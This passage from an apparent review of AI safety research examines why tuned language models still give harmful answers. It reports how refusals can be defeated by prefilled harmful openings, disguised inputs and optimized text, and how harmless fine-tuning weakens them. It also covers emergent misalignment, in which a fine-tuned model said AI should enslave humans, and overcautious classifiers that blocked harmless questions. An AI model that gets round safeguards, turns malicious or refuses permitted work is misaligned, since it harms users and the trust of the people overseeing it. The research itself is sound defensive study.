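A positive τ means the input lies closer to the safe group. After tuning, the two groups formed distinct clusters, especially in the deeper layers. The Llama models showed the same pattern. In the artificial language, DPO and unlearning pushed the clusters further apart than supervised fine-tuning did.

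The researchers also subtracted the weights before safety tuning from the weights after it. The difference was small and specialized, with a large effect on the activations of unsafe inputs and almost none on those of safe inputs. When they added more of this difference to a model trained with supervised fine-tuning, the model became harder to mislead and still handled safe inputs normally. Unlearning also worked through a small change of this kind, although its name suggests removal.

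Disguised unsafe inputs could get past the tuning because their activations resembled those of safe inputs, so the new weights barely acted on them. One test used task tokens that had appeared in the models' earlier training but not in their safety tuning. The same might happen with a real model if its safety data were mostly in English and a user wrote in another language. More varied safety data could plausibly help, because the model already has the tuned response but the input fails to trigger it.

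### Refusals that depend on their opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, asked where in an answer tuning has its effect. They took 330 harmful instructions and obtained a harmful answer to each one from a model whose safeguards no longer worked. They then compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B at every token of those answers:

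D_k = KL(π_tuned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Here x is the instruction and y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before token *k*. D_k measures how differently the base and tuned models would continue from that point. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the tuned model predicted the rest of the harmful answer much as the base model did.

The opening words have such a strong effect because refusals are predictable. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to these instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the base model begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so tuning could achieve most of its effect by making the opening more likely. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*,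 found that a small part of the vocabulary has a similarly large effect. Boosting 50 tokens such as "cannot" and "but" cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%.

The probability of a harmful answer h is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.9 once that token occurs, the model gives the answer 45% of the time. If tuning lowers only the first probability, to 0.0001, the answer becomes extremely rare, but the rest of it still has a probability of 0.9 whenever the first token occurs. The overall probability of an answer can therefore be low even if tuning has not changed the probability of its continuation.

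Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary training data does little to change the second factor. People who write example answers do not begin with bomb instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers itself, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning for the reward model to penalize.

They therefore created the missing examples. Each of 256 examples contained a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and a refusal that broke in partway through. The training minimized

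−log π(r | x, h_≤k)

where r is the refusal and h_≤k is the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time *k* was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers, to keep it from changing elsewhere. The table shows the share of the 330 harmful instructions that led to harmful answers under different conditions.

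| Condition | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Request followed by text optimized to defeat refusals | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The result supports the view that harmful output is a tuning problem, but the content of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number. The 256 examples covered a situation that Meta's much larger safety tuning had apparently missed. The recovery was also incomplete. Text optimized to get past the refusals still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, and further training on harmful examples could undo them.

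Later studies confirm that the tuning method affects how far into an answer the change extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, and the effect was still strong between tokens 20 and 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains the model to write an assessment of the request before it decides how to respond. The change still comes early in the answer, but it is spread across that assessment rather than located in the refusal phrase.

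### Explanations based on the training loss

Missing examples may not be the only reason for the pattern. In a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute it to the form of the training loss. Language models learn by minimizing a sum with one term for each token:

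L = −Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Early tokens are context for all later ones, so by this account many terms of the training loss help adjust the weights that shape the start of an answer. A late token contributes mainly through its own term, and passing through a longer context weakens its signal. Safety tuning would then be complete at the start of the answer but incomplete further on.

Pretraining uses the same summed loss, yet it teaches models to predict late words well, so the form of the loss is unlikely to be a complete explanation. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* avoids this objection by arguing that the base model can already finish a refusal. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of a refusal's next token rose sharply after the first few positions, to around 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose, but the study's proof assumes a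 value close to 1, so the proof describes an idealized case. The probabilities for harmful answers rose in the same way, which would explain why an answer that starts out harmful tends to stay harmful.

Bach and colleagues looked for unfinished tuning by listing the tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the tuned model. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful terms. Such a list is ambiguous evidence because probabilities add up to 1, so even complete tuning must make some tokens less likely if it makes others more likely.

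Their remedy still worked in most of the models they tested. They trained the models further, with a penalty on these tokens in harmful contexts, then tested each model by forcing it to begin its answer harmfully. The share of harmful results fell from 23.0% to 0.5% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen-3-8B, while scores on general tests barely changed. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share fell only from 85.9% to 44.3%. The figures from before the extra training also show that the newer small models were no more deeply tuned than Llama 2 and did far worse on this test.

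### Harm that stays readable after refusals weaken

If tuning mostly affects how answers begin, a model's activations might still differ between harmful and harmless requests when it fails to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found evidence of this partway through harmful answers. The researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and read the activations there. These activations gave a clearer signal that the answer was harmful the longer it had run. Activations at the answer's own words gave a much weaker signal.

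In the most thorough test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (November 2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues studied models whose refusals had weakened after fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data. They took eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters and trained probes on each one to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. Reusing the probes tests whether the information is still where it was, because a new probe might find it even if it had been rearranged.

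They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system inserts between the request and the model's reply.

At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as they had before fine-tuning. A randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time in every fine-tuned version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, however, the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of the scores, had narrowed. A median of 87% of the original gap remained in the versions that still refused, but only 38% in those whose refusals had weakened, because the scores of harmful requests had moved toward those of harmless ones.

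One example was a request for instructions on robbing a bank. The request was scored just before the model's answer, on a scale where 0 is the original Llama-3.1-8B model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. In the original model, the request scored 1.02 and the model refused. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the request scored 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, it scored 1.01 and the model still refused.

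A model's activations may therefore distinguish a harmful request from harmless ones even when the model answers it. Teaching such a model more about what counts as harmful would probably achieve little, as with GPT-5.4 in Uppaal and colleagues' test. The fault lies in the step from the request to the first words of the answer, and Cao and colleagues do not establish how that step works. Disguised inputs like those in Jain and colleagues' experiments may need a different repair, because they produced activations that resembled those of safe requests.

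The two readings are also relevant to over-refusal. Cao and colleagues gave the original models harmless requests written to look dangerous. The probes flagged only 1% to 6% of these as harmful at the end of the request, but 47% to 83% just before the answer. The earlier reading seems to track the content of the request, and the later one the model's inclination to refuse. However, the earlier reading also missed about half or more of the harmful requests from collections the probes had not been trained on.

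### From small open models to current products

The near-perfect scores in the main test partly reflect how Cao and colleagues chose their requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a probe could learn differences in style as well as content. On requests from new sources, the probes performed worse even in the original models. The fine-tuned versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the gap at the end of the request, compared with 46% just before the answer. The loss was still smaller at the earlier position, but the claim that nothing was lost there did not fully hold.

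Some of the change just before the answer is also unrelated to harm. A probe for request length lost some accuracy there too, though its decline tracked the loss of refusals much less closely. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either place. The drift may weaken refusals, or fine-tuning may change something else that causes both the drift and the loss of refusals. Lee and colleagues could say more about cause because they altered the components and watched the output change, but in a much simpler model.

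All these studies used explicit harmful requests or toxic text, so they don't show whether a model's activations would register an indirect warning sign such as the rope message.

It is also unclear how well the findings describe the models most people use. Cao and colleagues studied models of up to 32 billion parameters and did not test fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. Developers of the leading commercial models do not release the weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements on them. Training has also changed. OpenAI's reasoning models work through a written policy before they answer, and safe completion rewards many answers that do not open with a refusal. A safeguard that operates during the reasoning could depend much less on the first words of the reply.

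Cao and colleagues examined one small reasoning model, a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. After every round of fine-tuning, the harmfulness of a request could still be read from the model's internal activity at the end of the request. After training on general instructions, the signal was weaker just before the model began reasoning. The researchers could not connect this weakening to refusals because that training had almost stopped the model from reasoning, so its answers before and after were no longer comparable.

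## Experiments that change other stages: training data, later fine-tuning and filters

Safety tuning may leave harmful knowledge inside a model. Researchers and developers have tried keeping that knowledge out during pretraining and putting a filter around the finished model. Others have studied what happens when a customer trains a safety-tuned model further on harmless data. All these experiments change something other than the developer's safety tuning, so they help to show how much of a model's harmful output that tuning controls.

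### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training text

Most developers filter pretraining text only lightly. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes the usual filters as simple rules that remove particular web addresses or explicit profanity. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more targeted filter, which removed text on dangerous biology, would keep a model ignorant of the subject.

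For safety, the researchers used a proxy for weapons knowledge. It consisted of facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. A word search then flagged any document containing two or more of the terms, which left about 92% of the pretraining text unflagged. A small classifier trained on labeled documents, slower than the word search, then checked the flagged documents so that the harmless ones could be kept.

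For the main pretraining text, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word search caught. They used the classifier in only one version, for a smaller batch of text at the end of training, where it roughly halved the share of text removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. Many of the questions were easy to guess (always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%), so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format that hid the options, in which the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably lower scores on unrelated subjects.

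The filter's main advantage over tuning appeared when training continued. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. After further training on Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering remained as effective as before. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the kind of text the filter had removed, more than ten times as much as models protected by post-training alone. The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is not many and that a few thousand more would cost little. They think the protection depends mainly on how hard it is to collect good replacement text.

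For this kind of harm, a developer can lower the risk by removing the ability, whatever the tuning does. But this only limits what the model has memorized. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the abstract was placed before the question. A model that can search the web could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the supplied abstracts in this way, so combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. However, no combination held up when the model was both trained further and given the passages.

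The researchers also tried adding documents containing deliberately false biology, expecting the model to learn the wrong facts. The documents often raised its scores instead, perhaps because exposure to the subject helped it guess the right answers.

The study used small models that had not been tuned to act as assistants, so the experiment measured what they knew, not how they would respond to a person asking for help.

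### Harms that need no rare knowledge

Taunts, encouragement to suicide and the bad reply to the rope message consist almost entirely of ordinary words, so it is much less clear what a filter should remove to prevent answers like these.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues tried removing harmful text of every kind. They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labeled by GPT-4, and used it with a larger language model to score web text from 0 (safe) to 5. They then pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text. They safety-tuned every model, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems to see whether the safety tuning would last. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning.

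| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of moderately harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusals based on the most harmful text as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Adding rewritten texts, refusals and moral education helped a lot. One rewritten text turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The refusals were dialogues in which an assistant declined a request and gave a reason, and the moral education texts were such dialogues rewritten as articles.

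The researchers also marked harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining. When the model writes an answer, the system can drop candidate continuations that seem likely to lead to the tag. With tags added during pretraining, the share of harmful requests answered fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during fine-tuning.

A difference of five percentage points is small, and would be weak evidence by itself that filtering does harm. But O'Brien and colleagues tested models from the same project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently hold up better under further training. They speculate that filters can remove precise scientific facts because those come from a small number of documents, while tendencies such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request need no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost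 any text. This explanation fits both studies. If it is right, removing every discussion of suicide from the training text would not stop a model from encouraging suicide, and might leave the model less able to recognize a person in distress.

*Safety Pretraining* is also weaker evidence against the tuning diagnosis than its title suggests. The most effective additions were refusals and moral explanations, which closely resemble safety tuning data, but the model was trained on them earlier and in far greater quantity. The study is unclear about whether the model also refused more harmless requests. Its introduction mentions a modest increase, but its test on 300 such requests found none.

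Developers continue to combine the two stages. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the model's developers filtered sexual material and personal data out of its pretraining text. They then trained one copy of the pretrained model for safety and another for general ability, and used both as teachers for the final model. Filters aimed at individual harms are still only planned.

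### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Many companies fine-tune a released model for their own work. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that this can weaken refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers, and both models complied with more harmful requests than before.

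*Guardrails in Logit Space* (Bach and Tran, 2026) measured the effect with Alpaca, one of the collections used in the 2023 study. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave no harmful answers on their test. Afterwards, 24% to 32% of its answers were harmful, depending on how many new weights the researchers trained. For a Llama 3 model, the share rose from 1.4% to about 14%.

Their remedy follows from the finding that refusals depend heavily on their opening words. During fine-tuning they added a penalty to the training loss,

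λ · Σ (ℓ_original − ℓ_new)²

where ℓ is the raw score the model gives to a word such as "I" or "cannot" before the scores become probabilities. The penalty keeps these scores close to their original values. With it, at most 3.5% of answers from either model were harmful. A safeguard of this kind would presumably do less for the concerned reply to the rope message, which does not open with a refusal.

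*DataShield* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on Alpaca badly weakened Qwen2.5's safety but caused no obvious decline in Llama 3's, which is hard to reconcile with Bach and Tran's result. In the same study, removing the 20% of training examples that seemed most likely to weaken safety usually helped, but in one case Llama 3 still gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in a test, compared with 12.75% before fine-tuning.

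Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on five harmless datasets (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, June 2026). They checked how well each model had learned its new task, then gave it 1,840 harmful requests from four benchmarks. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the data and rarer after that. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start. The smaller Qwen model's rate of harmful answers fell from a high 27.0% to 8.5% after training on mathematics.

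After the same Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice science questions, an automated grader labeled 48.7% of its answers harmful, a large increase. This was largely because the model had lost the ability to hold a conversation. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many were a single letter. The model had learned to reply "A" or "C" to everything, including requests for help with a crime, and the grader had labeled many of these letters unsafe.

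Safety results depended on the benchmark and grader even when the answers made sense. After training on mathematics, the larger Llama model was safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. In the smallest Llama model, the share of harmful answers fell during training on Alpaca while the share of requests it complied with rose, which is possible because an answer can comply with a request without giving dangerous help. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether a fine-tuned model still writes coherent text before judging its safety.

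This makes any single percentage less reliable, including those from *Safety Pretraining*, which measured its models after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset. But it does not explain the whole effect. Alpaca trains models to write full answers, so incoherence is unlikely to be why models fine-tuned on it answer more harmful requests.

The method of later training also matters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing it with the solution to a mathematics problem, and the model learns from the result. Researchers at Amazon tested this method in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) and found that models could improve at reasoning while staying as safe or becoming safer on five benchmarks.

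The formula for the optimum of preference tuning suggests a reason. If the reward does not depend on harm, the reward gap Δ between safe and harmful answers is zero, so the factor exp(−Δ/β) is 1 and the odds of a harmful answer do not change. This result depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning lacks. It also would not hold for a reward that is related to harm, such as a user's approval.

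### Generative replay

A customer could protect a model's refusals by mixing some of the original safety data into the new training data, but developers rarely publish their safety data. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model generate a substitute. This is a form of generative replay, which reinforces a model's earlier training with examples the model generates itself.

The researchers prompt the safety-tuned model to write requests on safety-related topics and then answer them. They discard requests that are trivial, garbled, repetitive or off-topic. A second model checks the answers and flags the unsafe ones, usually less than 10%, which the researchers replace with safer answers. Finally, they fine-tune the model on 90% task data and 10% safety data. If there are enough corrected examples, they make up half of the safety data.

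If *r* is the share of safety data, the training minimizes

L_task + λ · L_safety, with λ = r/(1 − r)

where each L is the usual loss for predicting the example answers. With r = 0.1, λ is 1/9, so the new task still dominates.

How well the substitute works depends on how closely it resembles the original. The mismatch between the two sets of data splits exactly into two parts:

KL(original data ‖ substitute) = KL(original requests ‖ new requests) + E[KL(original answers ‖ model's answers)]

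The second part should be small, because safety tuning trained the model to give the original answers. The first part depends on whether the model generates the right kinds of request. Fang and colleagues could check this only for OLMo 2, the one model in the study whose developer had published its training data. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the new requests scored 0.46 and the new answers 0.65. Three public safety datasets averaged 0.29 for requests and 0.24 for answers. The substitute was clearly closer to the original data than the public datasets were, though its requests still did not match closely.

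The researchers fine-tuned four models on five tasks, including mathematics, sentence completion and medical questions. The table shows the average share of harmful answers afterwards for each kind of added safety data.

| Model | None | AEGIS (public) | BeaverTails (public) | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
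| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

OLMo 2's original safety data gave 0.60%, so the substitute did at least as well. Adding BeaverTails made three of the four models far worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy examples. A customer who adds a public safety dataset without checking it may do more harm than one who adds nothing.

In a further test on Llama 3, replaying the model's own answers without correcting them lowered the rate only from 6.28% to 5.91%. Leaving out the unsafe answers lowered it to 4.99%, and correcting them lowered it to 0.58%. Most of the gain therefore came from training on corrected answers to requests that the original safety tuning had not taught Llama 3 to handle. In this case the harmful output was a tuning problem, and the model could supply the missing examples itself.

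More safety data did not always reduce harmful answers. When its share rose from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Most models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on their new tasks, but Mistral lost about nine points on a test of pronouns and four on medical questions.

The study did not measure over-refusal, and one of its examples suggests that it should have. In that example, Llama 3 generated a prompt asking for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel, then agreed to help. Fang and colleagues treat that answer as a safety failure, but OpenAI's policy permits gore in a suitable artistic context.

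### Harm learned from narrow training, and unlearned

Fine-tuning can also make a model harmful in ways that do not appear in its new training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans.

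In a control experiment, the users in the examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security, and training on the same code did not have this effect. The effect seems to have depended on the kind of assistant the examples implied. It also differs from ordinary permissive output, because the model produced harmful output that nobody had asked for while still refusing many openly harmful requests.

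The effect is reversible. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI reported that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal answers. So a small amount of tuning can cause or correct harmful output without any change to pretraining. This is among the best evidence for the second claim of the tuning diagnosis, that tuning sets how readily a model produces harm. It is less certain that the repair lasts, because some models in Huang and colleagues' experiments readily relearned a misbehavior that harmless training had removed.

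### Claude Fable 5 and its safety classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and control which requests reach it. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5. It released Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations and Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has safety classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, initially Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. In its API, Anthropic blocks the request unless the customer has set up a fallback.

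Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so comparing them shows what the classifiers do. Anthropic ran a set of hacking tests with the system blocking flagged requests outright, and Fable 5 made no progress on any of them. The tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. This result involved no change in tuning, and the model's hacking ability remained available to approved users of Mythos 5.

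Strict filters also inconvenience people with harmless requests. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The question got a normal answer soon afterwards.

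Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Almost all of the flagged sessions could still be false alarms. If 1 of 10,000 sessions were dangerous and the classifiers flagged 400 (4%), at least 399 of the flagged sessions would be harmless.

The average also obscures large differences between tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers in June. Artificial Analysis found that the weaker model took over on about 8% of its tasks, while Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a test of graduate-level science, the system scored 93.18% when Vals AI let the weaker model answer the flagged questions and 55.56% when Vals AI counted those questions as failures.

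The fallback makes these errors less serious because a harmless user still gets a good answer from a slightly weaker model. Like the alternatives offered in safe completion, this lets the developer justify flagging requests that are less likely to be harmful. The argument is weaker for a biologist who needs the stronger model, or for a customer whose software receives only an error.

At the end of June, Anthropic added a classifier to block a newly reported way around its cybersecurity safeguards, accepting that it would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. In August it narrowed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, asked experts to comment on them, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, fallbacks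 on biology requests dropped by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gives no figure for how many it misses.

This procedure closely resembles Constitutional AI. The classifier is a trained model, and its mistakes also come from unclear rules and missing examples. A filter therefore moves part of the tuning problem into a smaller model, which the developer can retrain without altering the main one.

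Some harmless requests still trigger the fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, advises against using the models for professional biology research. It says that Claude Opus 5 now answers flagged biology requests, while Opus 4.8 still answers flagged cybersecurity requests. The classifiers read files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so a document can trigger a switch even if the question is harmless.

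A model that is less capable of causing harm doesn't need as cautious a filter. For Opus 5, Anthropic combined a filter with a change to training. It kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training data, and the model's cybersecurity fallback is triggered less often than Fable 5's, according to The Batch's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

Anthropic designed Fable 5's new classifiers for subjects where a model's expertise is the danger. They do not cover conversations about suicide and self-harm. The underlying model had become somewhat worse at those conversations, and Anthropic relied on its system prompt while it worked on the training. A classifier that sent the rope message to another model would help only if that model had learned to give a better reply.

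## Tests of released models by developers and outsiders

Outsiders cannot examine the weights of the leading commercial models, but they can send the models messages and judge the answers. Developers do the same before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies it. These tests measure how much harmful output remains after tuning, but the results depend heavily on how the testers choose prompts and grade answers.

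### How a safety test works

A tester chooses prompts, adopts a policy that defines acceptable answers, has a grader compare each answer with the policy, and reports a score, usually the share of answers that pass. A tester who uses the rope message has to decide whether to send it alone or at the end of a long conversation. A sympathetic reply that names hardware stores fails under OpenAI's policy but might pass under one that forbids only suicide methods.

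The grader is usually another language model, because people can't read many thousands of answers for every release. OpenAI uses such graders and reports the share of answers they label "not_unsafe", meaning the answers contain nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows. Grading errors matter most when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 3% of the harmless ones. The measured harm rate will be about 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and most of the flagged answers will be harmless.

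Researchers therefore check automated graders against human experts. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, tested chatbots on simulated users with psychological vulnerabilities and had 27 clinicians rate a sample of the replies. The grader's ratings correlated with an individual clinician's at 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, while two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at only 0.41. The grader was about as reliable as a second clinician, but that is a low standard because clinicians often disagree about how worrying a reply is. Ratings from two AI graders made by different companies correlated at 0.91, though these were ratings of whole conversations instead of single replies, and some of the agreement may come from shared errors.

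For yes-or-no labels, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is how often the grader and the human raters agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used a grader that matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.566. These figures imply that they would agree about 49% of the time by chance. When a grader disagrees with the human majority on more than a fifth of its labels, a gap of a few percentage points between two models may come from the grader's errors.

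### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI's main tests of harmful output are its Production Benchmarks, which consist of difficult conversations modeled on real use. OpenAI introduced them because its models were getting nearly perfect scores on its earlier tests, so it could no longer use those tests to tell whether a new model was better. It built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. The cases on mental health and self-harm are especially hard. According to OpenAI, they are typically very long conversations in which a past model has already behaved badly.

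OpenAI states that the error rates on such tests do not represent average use, so a score of 95% does not mean that 5% of ChatGPT's answers are harmful. OpenAI also runs the tests without the product's classifiers and other safeguards, so the scores are better evidence about tuning than about what users see.

A test built from past failures can make any later result look like progress. Moore and colleagues collected conversations in which chatbots had reinforced users' delusions. At least 64% of the original replies came from GPT-4o, and 86.2% of the relevant replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief. When the researchers reran the conversations with GPT-4o, the rate was 50.3%, although nobody had retrained the model for the test. The researchers had selected harmful conversations, and a bad answer that arose partly by chance often does not recur. The original product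 may also have used a system prompt or memories that the rerun lacked. OpenAI limits this problem by testing old and new models on the same cases, but this still puts a model at a disadvantage if the cases came from its own failures.

### GPT-5.2: gains in one version, losses in the other

GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 in two versions, Instant and a reasoning model called Thinking. The table gives the share of answers without disallowed content for seven of the eleven categories in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). "Emotional reliance" covers unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

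| Type of content | Instant (5.1) | Instant (5.2) | Thinking (5.1) | Thinking (5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit activity | 85.3% | 82.7% | 85.6% | 95.3% |
| Harassment | 83.6% | 77.0% | 74.9% | 85.9% |
| Hate | 89.7% | 80.2% | 82.4% | 92.3% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 95.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Self-harm | 92.5% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Mental health | 88.3% | 99.5% | 68.4% | 91.5% |
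| Emotional reliance | 94.5% | 93.8% | 78.5% | 95.5% |

The Thinking version improved or held steady in all eleven categories. OpenAI says reasoning helps its models follow specific policies, which may partly explain this, but GPT-5.1 Thinking could also reason and did much worse.

OpenAI describes both new versions as generally on par with or better than their predecessors. That is generous to the Instant version, whose failure rate on hate nearly doubled, from 10.3% to 19.8%. Its scores also fell for harassment, illicit activity and sexual content involving minors, and slightly for emotional reliance.

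OpenAI warns that the scores vary somewhat between runs, but the card gives neither margins of error nor the number of cases for these categories. Some categories may be very small. The four scores for personal data were 93.1%, 96.6%, 100% and 100%, which would fit a set of 29 conversations with two failures, one failure and none. In a set that small, each answer changes the score by more than three points. The declines of a point or two could easily be noise, but the drop of nearly ten points on hate is harder to dismiss as such.

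Progress between versions has also been uneven. OpenAI reported that the Instant model's score on the mental health test fell from 94.4% after an October 2025 update to 88.3% in GPT-5.1, then rose to 99.5% in GPT-5.2. These swings support the claim that training largely controls how often a model gives harmful answers. They also show that a model can get worse in one category while improving in another, and that its developer may have to fix the same behavior more than once.

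OpenAI's internal tests showed that GPT-5.2 Instant refused fewer requests for sexual text than before. For adults, OpenAI added safeguards around the model instead of relying only on training, and its tests suggested that the safeguards helped. For users it knew to be minors, it relied on protections already in place.

When OpenAI read the failures from a test that combined self-harm requests with images, it found that the grader had marked acceptable answers as unsafe.

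### GPT-6 Astra and risks that emerge from context

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Production Benchmarks. On a separate set of tests with harmful requests that included images, its score for hate fell, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. Together, these results suggest that the model had become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more cautious.

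OpenAI also tested this model on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The rope message is a short example of the problem. OpenAI tested the model both alone and with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's separate conversations. Astra improved on every set.

Another group of tests covered users under 18, this time with the product's protections for teenagers switched on. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the largest gains in the categories for eating disorders and for dangerous activities and age-restricted goods.

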